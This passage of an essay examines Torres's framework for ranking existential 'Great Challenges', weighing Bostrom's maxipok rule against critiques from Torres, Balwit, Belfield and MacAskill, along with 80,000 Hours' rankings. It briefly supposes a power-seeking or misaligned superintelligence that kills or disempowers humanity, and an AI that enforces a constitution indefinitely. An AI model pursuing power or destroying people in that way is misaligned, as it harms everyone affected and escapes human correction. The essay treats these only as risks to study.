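This is the second reading of Torres's urgency test, on which a problem is urgent if the deadline for acting on it is close, but Forethought also asks who will be able to do the work later. Forethought's approach also fits the proposal to count future resources as part of neglectedness. Superintelligent AI would be an enormous future resource, so a problem that can wait for it isn't neglected at all. It would be no help with a problem whose deadline comes before it arrives.

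Greg Colbourn, commenting on *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* in March 2025, objected that the paper assumes people can align or control a superintelligence. If they can't, nobody will be left to solve the problems the paper would put off. That would strengthen the case for working on alignment first, or for not building the system, and the paper's method for sorting the other problems would be of little use.

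### How 80,000 Hours ranks problems now

80,000 Hours once published numerical rankings. In 2016 it scored ten areas, placing health in the developing world last and concluding that risks from AI were over a thousand times more promising to work on, according to EA Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations*.

80,000 Hours' basic method is still to look for problems that are big, solvable and neglected, because, as Todd writes in *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, an extra person can have the greatest impact on them. It judges scale mostly by what a problem would mean for future generations. But it no longer takes the largest gaps between scores literally, since a very high score may be a mistake and work that looks unimportant can turn out to be useful. It treats the scores as one kind of evidence in an overall judgement.

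Small Wars Journal reproduced the resulting list in January 2026. Power-seeking AI came first, followed by extreme concentration of power and engineered pandemics. Two of these three would fit easily among Torres's Great Challenges. Climate change came ninth, below factory farming and wild animal suffering, neither of which humanity has to solve to survive.

80,000 Hours thinks climate change will be extremely damaging but is unlikely to end civilisation. It also points to existing funding. Philanthropists alone spent around $6–10 billion a year on climate change as of 2024, and the problem receives over ten times as much investment as engineered pandemics. Torres's tests don't include that spending. Urgency affects the 80,000 Hours ranking even though it isn't in the formula. The introduction to the list describes AI-related issues as "even more urgent" because human-level AI might arrive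 as soon as 2030.

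## The moral premise, and why Torres later rejected it

The three tests identify threats to humanity's survival, but they don't establish why survival should come before everything else. In a preprint of the 2018 article, Torres takes the reason from *maxipok*, Nick Bostrom's rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Torres calls maxipok the framework's "motivational decision-theoretic component". It provides the reason to reduce existential risk, and the Great Challenges are the risks Torres proposes to address first. By 2021 Torres had turned against the philosophy behind the rule.

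### Why Bostrom puts existential risk first

Bostrom's argument depends on how many people could still be born. If humanity avoids catastrophe it may last for hundreds of thousands of years, so nearly everyone who will ever live may be in the future. Torres gives an example from Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021), a critique of this way of thinking. Suppose 100 trillion people are still to come, and someone cuts the near-term risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point. The expected gain is

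100 trillion × 0.00000001 = 1 million lives.

Bostrom goes further in a passage that *Charting the precipice* quotes, suggesting that even the tiniest reduction in existential risk might be worth more than saving a billion people for certain.

The calculation assumes that a life counts equally whenever someone lives it, that creating a happy person is as good as saving one, and that expected value is the right guide even when probabilities are tiny. Total utilitarians, who want the largest possible sum of wellbeing, accept all three. Most moral philosophers are not total utilitarians, so it matters that Torres says in the 2018 paper that several independent arguments support the same conclusion.

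Toby Ord also appeals to conservatism, virtue and obligations to the past, as Haydn Belfield (2021) notes in *Response to Torres’ ‘The Case Against Longtermism’*. Andreas Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, finds less agreement on why extinction matters so much than on the need to prevent it. Billions of people will die even if humanity survives, many of them horribly, so extinction seems to be especially bad because it leaves no survivors. But these arguments don't all give extinction the same weight. A duty to carry on what our ancestors began is a reason to avoid extinction, but nobody can multiply it by 100 trillion, so unlike maxipok, it doesn't put existential risk ahead of every other cause.

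The multiplication can also fail on its own terms. Riley Harris's summary of *High risk, low reward* describes a challenge by the philosopher David Thorstad. In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has value *v* and carries the same risk *r* of extinction. Getting through this century is then worth

*v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + … = *v* / *r*.

Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of surviving the century by *f* × *r*, so the gain is *f* × *v*. Even removing the risk entirely (*f* = 1) is worth only one century of human life. A higher risk leaves more to prevent but also shortens the expected future, and the two effects cancel. Bostrom's astronomical figures therefore depend on the risk falling sharply at some point and staying low.

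### Torres changes their mind

Torres published a book defending the general idea of longtermism in 2017. Four years later, in the Aeon essay *Against longtermism*, they called longtermism "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". They had also argued, in a forum post under the username philosophytorres, that maxipok could have catastrophic consequences.

Much of the disagreement is about people who will never exist. In *A Harmful Idea*, a reply to one of their critics, Torres imagines that Joey hides a nuclear bomb in Manhattan, timed to kill a million people in 1,000 years. Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million people from being born at that date. If only total wellbeing matters, and the lives would have been equally good, Joey and Suzy do equal harm. Torres thinks Joey's act is far worse because only Joey's victims will ever exist.

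The critic was Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In *Response to Recent Criticisms of Longtermism*, Balwit asks readers to imagine that everyone on Earth discovers they are sterile. Many would grieve because they wanted children, but Balwit thinks there would be a further loss, since nobody would be around to laugh at a joke or listen to music. Torres denies that there would be any further loss. Neither example is likely to persuade anyone who already disagrees. Balwit observes that every theory of population ethics has highly counterintuitive conclusions, and Torres acknowledges problems with "person-affecting" views, on which an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody.

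Torres still cares about the distant future. They think that if people exist in 5,000 years, those people shouldn't have to deal with our nuclear waste. This is a duty not to harm whoever exists in the future, and it doesn't require us to bring as many people as possible into existence.

Torres later extended this criticism to the project of building human-level AI. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that much of the motivation for that project comes from a family of ideologies with roots in twentieth-century eugenics. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres urge researchers to build systems for defined tasks, for which they can develop safety protocols. The third Great Challenge had focused instead on the danger of a superintelligence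 with the wrong goals. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle* objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, although an effective altruist may worry about advanced AI without being a transhumanist. This is a good objection to using the acronym to describe individuals, but it doesn't affect the argument about whether engineers can make a general-purpose system safe.

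### Disasters that humanity survives

Torres mainly objects that longtermists have a reason to neglect any suffering from which humanity could recover. Bostrom described the worst disasters in history, including the world wars, as "mere ripples" in the big picture, and the collapse of civilisation as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". Climate change may displace 18 million people in Bangladesh by 2050, but Bostrom doesn't regard it as an existential risk unless warming runs out of control.

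Balwit accuses Torres of quoting Bostrom selectively. In the next sentence, Bostrom suggests that perhaps we should view both civilisational collapse and existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit adds that longtermists are only deciding where the next dollar should go, and thinks almost all of them would want society to spend much more on the climate than it does.

Torres replies that they never accused longtermists of not caring, and that the words "unimaginably bad" play almost no role in Bostrom's theory, whereas "existential risk" and "maxipok" play a large one. This seems right about the maxipok rule, though perhaps not about the people who follow it. Under the rule, a famine counts only insofar as it changes the probability of an existential catastrophe. A longtermist who cares about the famine for its own sake is drawing on some other principle.

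Torres and Balwit also disagree about a passage in Nick Beckstead's 2013 doctoral thesis. Beckstead suggests that, other things being equal, saving a life in a rich country may be substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Balwit answers that other things are not equal, since donations do more good in poor countries, and that Beckstead gave thousands of dollars to global poverty work while a graduate student. Torres thinks this misses the point, because a theory that implied we should kill babies would be a bad theory even if there were practical reasons not to.

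This makes the 2018 list look slightly odd. Environmental degradation has the weakest claim of the three challenges under maxipok, but Torres still put it in the top rank. They could defend that choice by saying that environmental degradation makes other risks worse, but Torres later wanted people to take climate change seriously whether or not it worsens other risks.

### A licence for extreme measures

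If the future is worth trillions of lives, almost any act that protects it may seem justified. Torres cites the mathematician Olle Häggström, who worried that such reasoning could justify a nuclear attack on Germany if that would prevent extinction. Torres also points to Bostrom's discussion of global mass surveillance as a way to stop individuals from misusing technology.

Belfield replies that the Germany case is a familiar objection to every form of consequentialism, and that longtermists don't have to be consequentialists. They can hold that people must not commit mass murder even to protect the future. As for surveillance, Belfield thinks Bostrom has misjudged where the threat comes from. State militaries and large companies have been mostly responsible for nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change, and Belfield expects the same of future biotechnology and AI. Watching everybody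 would then bring too little benefit to justify it. If Belfield is right, this also weakens the second Great Challenge, in which Torres stressed the danger from small groups and individuals.

Belfield doesn't think longtermists need to rely on tiny probabilities either. Ord puts existential risk this century at 1 in 6, and Belfield thinks good policies might reduce it by 1–10 per cent. Balwit adds that longtermists have written about the dangers of taking expected value too literally. Balwit also says that Häggström supports longtermism and resents Torres's use of the quotation.

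Torres's rejoinder covers only the first half of Balwit's essay and stops before the section on limits. It repeats the warning that someone who took Bostrom's view seriously could be led to a nuclear first strike. The replies show that a longtermist can reject such acts, but maxipok itself does not prohibit them. The prohibition has to come from another moral principle, and from people's willingness to stick to it when they believe the stakes are astronomical.

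### The attack from within longtermism

In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi keep the concern for the distant future but reject maxipok. They think decisions that fall well short of catastrophe can also change the future permanently.

In their main example, advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century. A strong world government would remove the danger, but it would also make society more authoritarian and less diverse, which would reduce the value of the future by 5 per cent for as long as civilisation lasts. If an unspoiled future is worth *V*, the expected values are

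without the government: 0.99 × *V* = 0.99*V*

with the government: 1 × 0.95*V* = 0.95*V*.

Maxipok favours the government because it gives the better chance of avoiding catastrophe, even though its expected result is worse. The example is also relevant to the "supersingleton" that Torres proposed in 2019.

The rule would still work if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or close to the best possible, because then only the chance of avoiding the almost worthless ones would matter. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption *Dichotomy* and consider three defences of it. One is that any decent civilisation will eventually reach the best kind of society. They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is right and not care. Another is that value has a ceiling, which most surviving civilisations would nearly reach. The ceiling would have to be low enough for most of them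 to get near it, but high enough that humanity isn't already close to it.

The third defence is that the best use of resources may be so much better than any other that all other futures are worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they don't think it would justify the assumption. Different groups might divide up space, and the value of the future would then depend on how much space went to those who used it well.

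Their argument also requires such differences to last. AI could make that possible by enforcing a constitution indefinitely, since a digital system can keep exact copies of itself and check that its goals haven't changed. They think a lasting lock-in of values or institutions this century is at least as likely as extinction.

A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, the short version of the paper, replied that a heuristic can't be true or false, and that Bostrom called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. That is a fair defence of Bostrom, but a rule that usually works isn't enough for Torres's framework, which has to justify ranking three problems above all others. MacAskill and Assadi would prioritise any event where the surrounding decisions change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 per cent. If Torres's "significant loss of expected value" meant a loss that size, the list would probably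 include many more than three problems.

### The tests without maxipok

Torres doesn't appear to have commented on the great challenges framework since the break, and criticizing longtermism is not the same as withdrawing the framework. Torres still thought humanity was in danger, and in *A Harmful Idea* put the probability of human extinction this century at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent and expected it to grow. The framework's three tests don't mention trillions of future people, so they could have another moral basis.

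The simplest alternative is to count only harm to the roughly eight billion people alive today. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point, which is worth a million lives in Greaves and MacAskill's example, is then worth only about 80. Reducing it by a whole percentage point is still worth 80 million. Tiny reductions in risk therefore lose most of their appeal, but large ones remain extremely valuable.

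On this basis, the second Great Challenge easily stays on the list, since an engineered pandemic could kill billions of people within a few years. AI stays on it if superintelligence is likely to arrive within the lifetimes of people alive today. But those people would also benefit if superintelligence cured their diseases, so someone who is already ill might accept more risk to get it sooner. Environmental degradation qualifies because it is already doing harm, though much of the worst damage would come later.

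This basis is weak in that it makes extinction much less special. Balwit compares a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity with one that kills everyone. For a longtermist, killing the last 1 per cent accounts for almost all the loss. If only people now alive count, it adds 80 million deaths to nearly eight billion. Diseases and poverty that kill millions would then compete directly with threats to the species, and a problem could deserve priority even if humanity could survive without solving it.

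Duties to the next few generations give environmental degradation a much stronger claim. People born in 2100 will inherit the climate and whatever species are left, and they have no say in what we do now. The spread of destructive technology also qualifies, because a published method for making a pathogen will still be dangerous to them. However, large policy changes affect which people meet and have children, so it can be hard to say that a policy harmed particular people who would not have been born without it.

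The duty to the next generation is awkward to apply to AI, because a misaligned superintelligence that killed everyone in 2040 would leave no next generation to harm. On Torres's view of people who never exist, the only people wronged would be those alive at the time. The duty would apply if the AI left some people alive but powerless, much as humans conserve giant pandas, because those people's children would have to live in that world.
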